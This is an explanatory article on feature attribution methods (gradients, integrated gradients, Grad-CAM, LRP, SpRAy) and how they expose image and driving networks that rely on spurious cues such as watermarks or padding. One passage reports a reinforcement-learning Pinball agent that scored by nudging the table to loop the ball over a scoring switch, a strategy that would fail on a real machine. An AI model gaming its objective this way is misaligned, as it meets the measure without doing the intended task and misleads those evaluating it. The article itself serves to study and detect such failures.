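# Inspecting feature attributions to find neural networks that rely on irrelevant inputs and fail under noise

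## What an attribution map shows and what makes an input inconsequential

A feature attribution scores each part of a neural network's input, such as a pixel, a moment of sound or a sensor channel, by how much the network's output depended on it. An attribution map shows those scores over the input. Engineers and researchers use these maps to find networks that reach right answers by relying on inputs irrelevant to the task, and they expect those networks to fail when a camera is noisy or conditions change.

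### Classifiers and clean accuracy

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. For a photograph, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels. The output depends on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers that set how strongly each value in one layer affects the values in the next. A neural network used as a classifier computes a score for every label in a fixed list, such as "ship", "horse" or "car", and gives the input the label with the highest score. The same questions arise for networks that output a quantity, such as a steering angle.

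Developers train a classifier on examples that people have labelled, instead of writing its rule by hand. The training procedure starts from random weights and changes them little by little until the outputs mostly agree with the labels. Developers hold back a random share of the examples as a test set. Clean accuracy is the proportion of right answers on such a test set, which comes from the same source as the training data and has nothing added.

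High accuracy on clean test data means that a network has done more than memorise its training examples, but it does not show which inputs the network uses. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used at least three rules to tell them apart: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or location. The test pictures had the same arrangement, so accuracy on them could not show which rule the network had learned. It had learned location, and it did no better than random guessing when the researchers moved the objects.

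The example is artificial, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, the usual design for images, could not have taken this shortcut. But the problem is general. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) points out that infinitely many functions fit a finite training set perfectly, and developers have only limited control over which one training produces. More data does not reliably help, because a large dataset can repeat the same accidental pattern thousands of times.

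The problem is commonly named after Clever Hans, a horse famous in Germany in the early twentieth century that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to small involuntary movements of the questioner. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, use the name "Clever Hans" for models that score well by exploiting an accidental regularity in their training data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that several research communities study this fault under different names and mostly cite their own members.

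### Reading a map

When a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a ship at sea, an attribution map of that decision might tint the high-scoring areas red and leave areas with scores near zero untinted. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe maps of this kind, in which the high scores fall on the wheelhouse for some ships and on the sails or the bow for others. Someone who sees a red wheelhouse and an untinted sea will conclude that the network recognises ships by their parts. If the waves were red and the hull untinted, the same person would suspect that the network was detecting open water.

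This kind of attribution map explains one output for one input. Two ship photographs can produce very different maps, and averaging them loses most of the information. The average map for the ship class is brightest at the centre of the image, which is presumably where photographers tend to put ships. Inspection therefore requires looking at many individual maps, or at least at well-chosen ones.

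An attribution map also shows which part of an image matters to the network, but not why. If the map marks a hull in red, the network may be responding to the hull's outline, colour or texture. Singla and Feizi (2021) had this problem in *Salient ImageNet* when they mapped what single neurons in an image classifier respond to. One neuron's map covered both a cougar and some wires in the same picture. They needed a second technique, which alters the image to strengthen the neuron's response, to show that the neuron was responding to the wires.

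Attribution maps are also called "heatmaps" or "saliency maps" and, in papers on driving, often "attention maps". The last name can mislead because many modern networks contain a component called attention, which computes weights for combining pieces of the input, and some researchers draw those weights directly as a map. Whether the weights match what the output depends on has to be tested. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) compared attention-based estimates of which objects matter to a driving model with a causal reference, obtained by analysing what the model would have done if the scene had been different. The attention-based estimates missed some objects that mattered and flagged others that had little or no effect on the driving. They worked well on straight single-lane roads and worse at intersections and on multi-lane roads.

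### Core inputs, inconsequential inputs and spurious cues

To call a map suspicious, a person needs a view about which inputs should matter. A core input, such as a pixel of the object that the classifier has to name, bears on the right answer. An inconsequential, or irrelevant, input is one whose value has no bearing on the right answer, in the judgement of someone who knows the task. A spurious cue is an inconsequential input that correlates with the label in the training data.

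Researchers who study image classifiers usually define these ideas in terms of the object. Singla and Feizi call a visual feature core if it is always part of the object's definition, and spurious if it tends to appear alongside the object without being part of it. Their example of a spurious feature is fingers in photographs of the class "band aid". *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) defines the terms similarly and adds a useful check, which is that an image can belong to the class without the spurious cue, and the cue can appear in images of other classes. Fur, for example, is a core feature of an otter.

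An inconsequential input can come to affect a network's output in two ways. One is that it was correlated with the label during training. If many horse photographs carry a photographer's watermark and other photographs don't, a change of weights that makes the network respond to the watermark will reduce its errors, and training will keep that change. Delzer and Bender add that networks tend to rely on whichever predictive cue is simplest to fit. A watermark always has the same shape, while horses come in many poses, so the network may well rely on the watermark.

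The other way involves no correlation. Suppose every training picture has a black border, which the network receives as zeros. Standard training procedures change a first-layer weight in proportion to the input value it multiplies. A border pixel is always zero, so its weights keep their random starting values. This does no harm while the border stays black, because the weights are multiplied by zero. If something else appears there, those random weights pass it into the network. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves a general version of this for networks with two layers. If the training data never vary in certain directions, the first-layer weights in those directions keep their starting values, and under certain conditions a small, well-chosen change in those directions flips the output.

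Clean accuracy doesn't reveal either problem, because the test pictures have the same watermarks and black borders as the training pictures. A classifier that relies on the watermark is likely to fail when the watermark is missing or appears on a picture of a car, whereas one with leftover border weights is likely to fail when the border is no longer black. Random camera noise is enough to change the border in this way.

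### Who decides that an input is irrelevant

The definition of an inconsequential input unavoidably depends on someone's judgement. In the stars-and-moons problem, nothing in the training pictures indicates that shape is the intended rule and location is the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

In practice, a developer, a doctor or a crowd may judge whether an input is relevant. Singla and Feizi used a crowd to judge features from 232 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each class, they picked the five neurons that contributed most to the prediction. Five paid online workers looked at what each neuron responded to and decided whether it was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. If most of them chose a separate object or the background, the feature counted as spurious, as 160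 of the 1,160 features did. The procedure is cheap and repeatable, but its criterion is narrow because it defines anything outside the main object as spurious.

Researchers also use other criteria. Bell and Wang surveyed 287 machine-learning papers and sorted their reasons for calling a correlation spurious. The most common reason, found in 126 papers, was that the correlation would not hold on new data. Irrelevance to the task was a reason in 104 papers, potential harm in 80, and that a person would not use the correlation in 53; a paper could be counted under more than one reason. Only 12 used the textbook statistical criterion, that the correlation is not causal. That criterion would be awkward for engineers anyway, because a non-causal correlation can still be useful for prediction. The tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so neither causes the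 other, yet someone could predict the tide fairly well from moonlight.

Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what the developer wanted. One of their examples is an ImageNet photograph of an angler holding up a fish, for which the correct label is "tench". ImageNet has labels for "sturgeon" and "scuba diver" but none for "angler" or "person", so the person counts as irrelevant despite filling much of the picture. If ImageNet had a label for "angler", the same pixels could be core features.

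A watermark is irrelevant by nearly every criterion, so the choice of criterion matters little. Water around a ship is a harder case. It is spurious on the object-based definition, because a ship in dry dock is still a ship. But most ships are on water, and the association is stable across much of the world. People also use context and recognise objects faster in expected surroundings, although Geirhos and colleagues note that missing context affects people much less than it affects networks.

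Image classifiers use backgrounds. *Noise or Signal* (2020) reports that models can classify accurately from backgrounds alone, and that they can misclassify an object placed in front of a background from another class. Newer models use backgrounds too. In *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), Bersch, Tran and Roig tested 35 of them. When they cut objects out and put them on a plain or random background, accuracy dropped by about 12 to 16 percentage points, though the odd look of the cut-outs may explain some of the drop. When they erased the object and filled the hole with plausible scenery, six representative models still predicted the missing object's label 13.3 percent of the time on average, out of a thousand possible labels. They also pasted objects onto progressively less fitting backgrounds, and accuracy fell steadily, by 9 to 19 points from the best-fitting to the worst.

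So the water is real evidence of a ship, but a network that relies on it can fail when the surroundings are unusual. Whether the water counts as inconsequential depends on the test. It does if the test is whether changing the water would leave the right answer the same, but not if the test is whether the water affects the probability that a ship is present. A harbour authority whose cameras only ever see ships afloat may be happy with a network that uses water, but a shipyard should not be, since its ships may be out of the water. Someone reading an attribution map with red on the waves has to decide which test applies before calling the network faulty, and the map does not provide the information needed to decide.

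### Two separate claims

Sensor noise is random error that a camera, microphone or other instrument adds to the input. A disturbance is any change in conditions between training and use, including noise, weather, blur or a missing cue. The practical case for inspecting attribution maps rests on the claims that doing so reveals when a network relies on inconsequential inputs and that networks found in this way fail under noise or disturbance.

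Reliance on irrelevant inputs and failure under noise are often discussed together, most clearly in work on self-driving cars. Zewe (2021), in *These neural networks know what they're doing*, worries that a network meant to keep a car in its lane might learn to steer by the bushes at the side of the road. IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020) announced a compact driving network whose attention, according to its developers, fell on the curbside and the horizon, as it should. The developers also reported that noise in the camera images was "an insurmountable problem" for other networks, while theirs coped. It is natural to infer that their network coped with noise because it attended to the right parts of the image.

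That inference needs separate evidence, because either claim can be true without the other. A map may correctly show that a classifier relies on a watermark, yet the classifier may still do well on grainy photographs because a watermark can stay legible through a good deal of grain. A network that uses only core inputs may still fail under noise, because noise affects those inputs too. Reliance on irrelevant inputs can also cause a failure even when the map doesn't show that reliance or the person reading the map overlooks it. Testing the first claim means comparing maps with how a network behaves when someone deliberately changes its input. Testing the second means comparing networks with and without suspicious maps under the same disturbance.

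*Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) found that an LSTM, a type of network that carries a memory from one video frame to the next, did best on recorded driving data but failed to drive properly under disturbance. This is good evidence that accuracy on recordings is a poor guide to robustness. It is much weaker evidence that the LSTM failed because it attended to roadside bushes, since noise can make a network fail for other reasons. Ramin Hasani, one of the developers, told Zewe a year later that the difference in the networks' attention had been "a cool observation, but we didn't quantify it".

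## How attribution maps are computed

An attribution score measures how a change to the input affects the output, and methods differ in which change they use. Some measure how fast the output responds to a tiny change in a pixel, while others measure how much of the output is lost when a pixel or region is removed. The two kinds of method can give opposite results for the same pixel, so a map is hard to interpret without knowing which kind produced it.

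In the formulas below, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ is the input and $S_c(x)$ is the network's score for class $c$.

### Small changes

The input gradient is the derivative of the class score with respect to each input:

$$g_i(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

If the derivative $g_i$ is 3, raising pixel $i$ by a thousandth raises the score by about three thousandths. A program computes these derivatives by running the network once on the picture and then applying backpropagation, the procedure used in training, which finds them all in one pass from the output back to the input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned the derivatives into maps. A colour pixel has three values, and they used the largest of the three absolute derivatives as the pixel's value in the map. They argued that the class score is roughly a linear function of the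 pixels near any given picture, and that in a linear function the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. The approximation may be poor for a change as large as removing an object.

Raw gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivatives fluctuate at very small scales. They moved in tiny steps from one image to a slightly noisy copy that looked identical to it. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel changed a lot. Their remedy was to average the gradient over $m$ noisy copies:

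$$\hat g_i(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} g_i(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2)$$

They found that a noise level $\sigma$ of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range usually worked well, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses similar settings, with 5 to 20 percent noise and about 50 copies. It does not settle whether the speckle comes from the method or reflects something the network uses, in which case smoothing would hide it.

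Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye, partly by whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. This favors legible maps, but it is a bad criterion for finding networks that rely on backgrounds, because an accurate map of such a network would fail it.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its input, giving $x_i \, g_i(x)$. In a linear model, this is exactly what the input adds to the score. In other models, it uses the slope at the current picture to estimate how much the score would fall if the input went to zero, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains. The estimate is inaccurate when the slope changes as the input goes to zero.

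### Removing parts of the picture

Occlusion actually removes something. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph, ran the network at each position and recorded the probability of the correct class. The score of a region $r$ is the drop in output when the square covers it:

$$R_r = S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with } r \text{ covered})$$

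When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of the right breed fell sharply and the network's top label became "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball.

The method needs no access to the network's weights, but it needs one run per position, and the result depends on the size of the square and what fills it. A grey square over a dog's face may be unlike anything in the training data, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) warns that this alone can lower the score. Blurring the region is a milder alternative. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022) describes a more careful version that averages over plausible fillings, but this version took 70 minutes on average to explain a decision by one common network.

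LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) hides several regions at once. As Abhishek and Kamath describe it, the program makes many copies of the picture with different regions hidden and runs the network on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. Such a model has the form

$$h(z) = w_0 + \sum_r w_r z_r$$

where $z_r$ is 1 if region $r$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The weight $w_r$ is the region's score. It is roughly the average effect of showing the region, across copies in which other regions may be missing too. Every pixel in a region gets the same score, so the map is coarse.

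### Adding up gradients from a baseline

A network's output can change steeply as the input moves from zero toward a given picture, yet be flat at the picture itself. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, even though changing the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

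Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of anything to see, often a black picture. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the actual picture and adds up the gradient along the way:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

A program approximates the integral by computing the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5 percent of the right value, though a translation system needed up to 1,000. The scores should sum to the difference between the outputs at the picture and at the baseline. If they don't, the program needs more points.

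Any path from the baseline to the picture gives scores with the same sum, so choosing a straight line requires another reason. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for it from a list of requirements. For example, an input that the function ignores should get zero, and two networks that compute the same function should get the same map. They prove that among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line always gives equal scores to two inputs that play interchangeable roles and have equal values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that the method still depends on assumptions, because proofs of this kind fix the family of methods and the path in advance.

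### Two cues that hide each other

Suppose that a horse classifier has only two inputs: $x_1$ is 1 if a horse is visible, and $x_2$ is 1 if a watermark is present. Its score for "horse" is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

The photograph has both, so the input is $(1, 1)$, and the baseline is $(0, 0)$. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) used a small network of this form to show how several methods fail when an output has reached its maximum.

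At $(1, 1)$ the sum is 2, well above the ceiling of 1, so a slight change to either input leaves $f$ at 1. Both gradients are therefore 0, and so is gradient times input. SmoothGrad also gives nearly 0, because with noise of 0.2 on each input, the sum falls below 1 in only about two samples out of 10,000. Removing the horse gives $f(0, 1) = 1$ and removing the watermark gives $f(1, 0) = 1$, so removing one cue at a time also gives 0 for both. All four methods produce an empty or nearly empty map, even though the output depends only on these two inputs.

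Integrated gradients does better. The points on the line are $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where $f = \min(1, 2\alpha)$. The derivative with respect to each input is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches one half and 0 from then on, so

$$IG_1 = IG_2 = (1 - 0)\int_0^{1/2} 1 \, d\alpha = 0.5$$

The two scores sum to 1, which is $f(1,1) - f(0,0)$. LIME also gives 0.5 to each cue if it weights the four combinations of visible and hidden cues equally, because one combination hides both cues. But that combination is the furthest from the original picture, and the less weight it gets, the closer both scores come to 0.

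The empty maps are dangerous because $f(0, 1) = 1$, so a photograph of a car with the watermark gets the full score for "horse". Someone who covered the watermark on a horse picture and saw no change would wrongly conclude that the network ignored it. When two cues are each sufficient and both are present, neither the gradient nor any test that removes one thing at a time reveals that the network uses them.

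A tester has to remove both cues or keep only one to expose such a pair. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) automated the second approach in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*. Their program looks for the smallest region of an image that keeps the class score as high as before when the rest is blurred. For one photograph of a porcupine, about 15 percent of the picture scored higher than the whole. This search might still miss the watermark in the example, since it could select only the horse.

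Integrated gradients has limitations too. It also gives 0.5 to each cue for the function $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$, but there the watermark alone produces only half the score. Two networks can therefore have identical maps even if they would respond quite differently to the watermarked car. The method can also assign nothing to an input that is necessary. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the point $(1, 3)$, Sundararajan and colleagues show that it gives the whole score to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$, although removing $x_2$ would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Occlusion does detect that $x_2$ is necessary. Another method, which averages over every order in which the inputs could be switched on, splits the score equally, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between this answer and that of integrated gradients "somewhat subjective".

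### Working back through the layers

Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation and VisualBackProp all use values from inside the network. In a convolutional network, each layer produces feature maps, which are grids that record how strongly a learned pattern appears at each place in the picture. Later layers tend to have coarser grids and detect more complex patterns.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, usually works on the last convolutional layer. It first gives each feature map $A^k$ a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score over the map's $Z$ cells. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

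$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Each location in a grid gets a high score if patterns that favour the class are active there. The grid of scores is then stretched to the size of the image to give the final map.

Grad-CAM is close to gradient times input, with learned features in place of pixels, so it also uses a local slope to estimate the effect of removing a feature. It has the same weakness, because if the ceiling in the two-cue example came after the last convolutional layer, every weight would be 0. Grad-CAM is good at separating a cat from a dog in the same picture, but its maps are coarse. The networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used had 14 by 14 grids, so in a picture 224 pixels wide each cell covers a block 16 pixels wide. A small watermark may appear only as a blurry patch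 in one corner.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output and hands it down one layer at a time until it reaches the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, and Lapuschkin and colleagues write the rule as

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

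Here $R_j$ is the score that neuron $j$ has received, and $z_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ contributed to it, typically its activation times the connecting weight. If a neuron has a score of 0.8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. Each neuron passes on everything it received, so the pixel scores sum to the output:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is designed to divide the network's output among the input pixels, rather than measure how the output responds to a small change in them. A pixel gets a negative score if it counted against the class.

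The sum rule is a weak constraint. Bach and colleagues point out that many different divisions satisfy it, including a useless one that gives every input the same sign as the prediction and so can never show evidence against it. The basic rule also fails when the contributions to a neuron cancel out, because the denominator is then close to zero. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* addresses this in the final layer by adding a constant to the absolute value of the denominator, which loses some of the score.

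How far LRP differs from a gradient method depends on such details. Shrikumar and colleagues report that the original rules, without numerical adjustments, amount to gradient times input up to a scaling factor. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. For example, the two-cue function can be written as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$. At $(1, 1)$ the hidden neuron is at zero, so both inputs get 0. For non-negative inputs, the same function can be written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, whose hidden neurons have scores of 2 and −1 at the same point. If the constant −1 inside the second neuron gets no share of that neuron's score, each input gets $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. If the constant does get a share, both inputs get 0.

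VisualBackProp came out of work on self-driving cars. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, wanted a debugging tool fast enough to run alongside a steering network. The procedure has four steps:

1. Average the feature maps in each layer, so that there is one grid per layer.
2. Enlarge the grid of the deepest layer to the size of the grid before it.
3. Multiply the two grids cell by cell.
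4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the result until it reaches the size of the picture, then rescale the values to between 0 and 1.

Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a pixel is bright only if it belongs to regions that were active in every layer. For a pixel with value $X$, the score works out as

$$\phi(X) = c \, X \sum_{P} \prod_{e \in P} a_e$$

where the sum runs over all paths $P$ from the pixel to the last convolutional layer, the $a_e$ are the activations along a path, and $c$ is a constant.

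The formula includes the activations but not the weights that connect them, and it has no term for the output, so the map is the same whichever output someone wants to explain. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) notes that the method ignores the fully connected layers, which turn the convolutional features into the final output, and so doubts that it truly finds the region that contributed. An example from Zeiler and Fergus shows that the most active features can differ from the ones the output depends on most. In one picture of a car, the most active feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the classification suffered most when they covered a wheel.

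Bojarski and colleagues argue that deep feature maps contain little information irrelevant to the output, and on road images their VisualBackProp maps looked much like LRP's. The argument may hold for a well-trained steering network, but it is a risky assumption when the aim is to find out whether a network is well trained. Strictly, VisualBackProp shows where the convolutional layers were active, not how the output would change if an input were altered slightly or removed.

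### Choices that change the picture

Even with the method settled, the person making the map still has several choices.

A removal score always compares the picture with a baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing one by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" and, in some cases, averaging over several baselines. The choice can determine whether a cue appears at all. In the two-cue example, changing the baseline from $(0, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, a picture with the watermark but no horse, changes the integrated gradients from 0.5 to 0 for both cues.

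Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel an attribution of 0, because it multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. Smilkov and colleagues raise the same problem for gradient times input, which in effect has a baseline of zero. If black is coded as 0, a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted. The problem matters even more for the black borders with leftover random weights discussed earlier, which both methods leave blank. The plain gradient can reveal such a border, because it measures what a slight change would do. It is therefore the more natural choice for someone worried about sensor noise, and the squared gradient directly predicts the effect of small random noise.

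Maps of the same picture can differ greatly depending on which output they explain. Bach and colleagues mapped the evidence for "6" in a handwritten 2, and the lower part of the digit counted in favour while the upper arc counted against. The map also depends on whether it explains the raw class score or the probability that the network computes from all the class scores. A pixel can raise the probability of "horse" just by lowering the score for "cow", so a map of the probability mixes evidence for one class with evidence against its rivals. Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores, as did Selvaraju and colleagues.

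A negative gradient means that brightening the pixel would lower the class score, but the pixel isn't necessarily evidence against the class. In an example from Smilkov and colleagues, a dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background has positive ones, even though the class is the same. They got clearer maps of everyday photographs by taking absolute values, while signed values made sense for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. In methods such as LRP, however, the sign does distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it, and taking absolute values loses that distinction.

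Attribution maps have no standard colour code. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses red in its tissue images for evidence for the class and blue for evidence against it. Sundararajan and colleagues use green for positive attributions and red for negative ones in their eye scans. A few pixels often have gradients far above the rest, and Smilkov and colleagues found that maps could come out almost entirely black unless they capped the values, for instance at the 99th percentile. Many programs also rescale each map to its own maximum, so the brightest spot looks equally bright whether the network depended on it heavily or hardly at all, and brightness can't be compared between pictures.

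### Transformers and recent practice

Many current vision models are transformers. They cut the picture into patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers and mix the lists in layers built on attention, the weighting component mentioned earlier. Most of the methods above also work on transformers. The input gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients only need a network with usable derivatives, and occlusion and LIME only need its outputs. Grad-CAM needs features laid out on a grid, so using it requires arranging the patches back into one. VisualBackProp depends on convolutional layers and has no direct equivalent for transformers.

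LRP needs extra rules for attention layers. Bach and colleagues designed it for neurons that add up separate contributions from their inputs and then apply a function to the total, but an attention layer multiplies its inputs by weights that depend on those inputs.

Plotting the attention weights directly takes less computation than any of these methods. But Sundararajan and colleagues objected in 2017 that an input can also affect the output through routes the weights don't show. They were writing about an older kind of network with attention.

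Recent work on other kinds of model suggests using more than one method. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied networks that play Atari games or control a simulated human body. They used LRP for their main results because its maps were sharp, then repeated the key analyses with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and a perturbation method because there was no correct map to compare against. They also added up the scores within each object, such as the ball or the paddle in Pong, so that they could compare numbers instead of pictures. Methods can be compared in the same way for transformers, and the comparison is most informative when the methods measure different things. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad would both have missed the watermark in the two-cue example, so their agreement would have proved very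 little.

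## Irrelevant cues that inspection has exposed in images and sound

The watermarked horse photographs in the earlier examples have a real counterpart in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. About a fifth of its horse pictures carry a source tag, a short line of text crediting the picture's origin. Researchers didn't notice this pattern until they inspected attribution maps.

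### A source tag on horse photographs

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on this dataset. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of a picture as a long list of statistics and passes the list to a linear classifier. The other was a neural network pretrained on other photographs and then trained on PASCAL VOC. Both had excellent test accuracy on horses, but for the same picture, the neural network's LRP map marked the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector map was strongest on the source tag in the lower left corner.

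The researchers then cut the tag out of horse photographs, which weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision considerably but left the neural network's almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

The agreement between the maps and the edits is strong evidence of reliance on the cue. The cue got into the data by accident, unlike the snow in the well-known husky and wolf study, in which researchers trained a bad classifier on purpose. The comparison also shows that a model can be trained on data containing a spurious cue without using it.

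Neural networks can still pick up this cue. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) reports the same fault on PASCAL VOC 2007. A Bayesian neural network has a range of plausible values for each weight, so it produces a range of maps for one picture. A person can then check whether a highlight is stable across them. The maps highlighted the watermark with high certainty in one horse picture and the rider with high certainty in another. The rider is also irrelevant under the object-based definition, since a horse without a rider is still a horse. So even the neural network in the original comparison, whose map showed the horse and rider, may have relied partly on a spurious cue.

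An attribution map can also expose a fault when it fails to highlight an input that should matter. Lapuschkin and colleagues mapped a network that played the Atari game Pinball better than people do, and found that after long training the maps no longer highlighted the flippers. The network had learned to nudge the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely. This strategy would fail on a real pinball machine, because the nudging would trigger a tilt and end the game.

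### Sorting maps into groups

Finding the tag took a person looking at maps one at a time, which is slow and depends on which pictures that person happens to open. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the maps of a whole class into groups. Anders, Marinč and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis*, describe the procedure in detail:

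1. Compute an LRP map for every picture in the class.
2. Shrink each map to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the scores in each cell. Every map is now a list of 400 numbers.
3. Compute the distance between every two lists, and link each map to its nearest neighbours, usually eight or ten of them. The link $a_{ij}$ between maps $i$ and $j$ is 1 if each is among the other's nearest neighbours, 0.5 if this holds in only one direction, and 0 otherwise.
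4. Use the links to estimate how many separate groups the maps form.
5. Assign the maps to groups and show the groups to a person.

The fourth step uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Let $A$ be the matrix of links and $D$ the diagonal matrix whose entries $d_i = \sum_j a_{ij}$ are each map's total links. Then

$$L = D - A, \qquad L_{\text{sym}} = D^{-1/2} L D^{-1/2}$$

To see why this matrix counts groups, give each map $i$ a number $v_i$. It follows from the definition that

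$$v^\top L v = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}(v_i - v_j)^2$$

This is zero only if linked maps always have the same number. Suppose the maps fall into four groups with no links between them. Then there are four independent ways to get zero, each giving 1 to the maps in one group and 0 to the rest, so $L$ has exactly four eigenvalues equal to zero. Rescaling to $L_{\text{sym}}$ doesn't change how many are zero. Groups in real data have a few stray links between them, so the four smallest eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is clearly larger. This jump is called the eigengap, and its position suggests how many groups to look for.

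SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's maps for horse pictures into four groups. The maps in one group marked a horse and rider, and those in another marked wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The maps in the remaining two groups marked the source tag, one group in upright pictures and the other in wide pictures. The tag probably formed two groups because SpRAy compares maps position by position, and the tag takes up a different share of the width in each format.

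SpRAy also exposed a fault in the neural network that had passed the horse test. The eigenvalues for "aeroplane" had large gaps, which suggested that the network recognised aeroplanes in several very different ways. One group of maps marked the edges of the picture. The network accepts only square inputs, so the software had padded the pictures at the borders, and the padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly uniform blue. When the researchers changed the padding method, the network's output changed strongly.

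The team had already looked through the maps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this cue. In a single aeroplane picture, a highlighted strip of blue at the edge looks like sky, and someone might excuse it as context or not notice it. The same strip in the same place on many pictures is much harder to dismiss. This is only one case, and the same team did both the manual inspection and the clustering, but it shows directly that looking at maps individually can miss a cue that the maps contain.

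A person still has to decide whether a group found by SpRAy is suspicious. SpRAy also works best for cues that stay in one place, because it treats two maps as similar when their scores are high at the same positions. Anders and colleagues tried another distance that ignores shifts and rotations. It grouped maps by shape, such as the face of a great grey owl wherever it appeared. They found these groups much harder to interpret and went back to the original distance.

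### Cues in ImageNet, and some that hardly mattered

Anders and colleagues applied SpRAy to VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network, on ImageNet. The dataset has 1,000 classes with about 1,300 training pictures each, too many to examine by hand, so they ranked the classes by how cleanly their attribution maps separated into groups. "Laptop" came first with a score of 4.77, far ahead of "stethoscope" at 1.28, and "sliding door" came last at 0.41. The laptop group consisted of computer-generated laptops in identical poses. This is an oddity of the dataset, but a laptop is still a core input for the class "laptop". A high rank therefore only indicates where to look.

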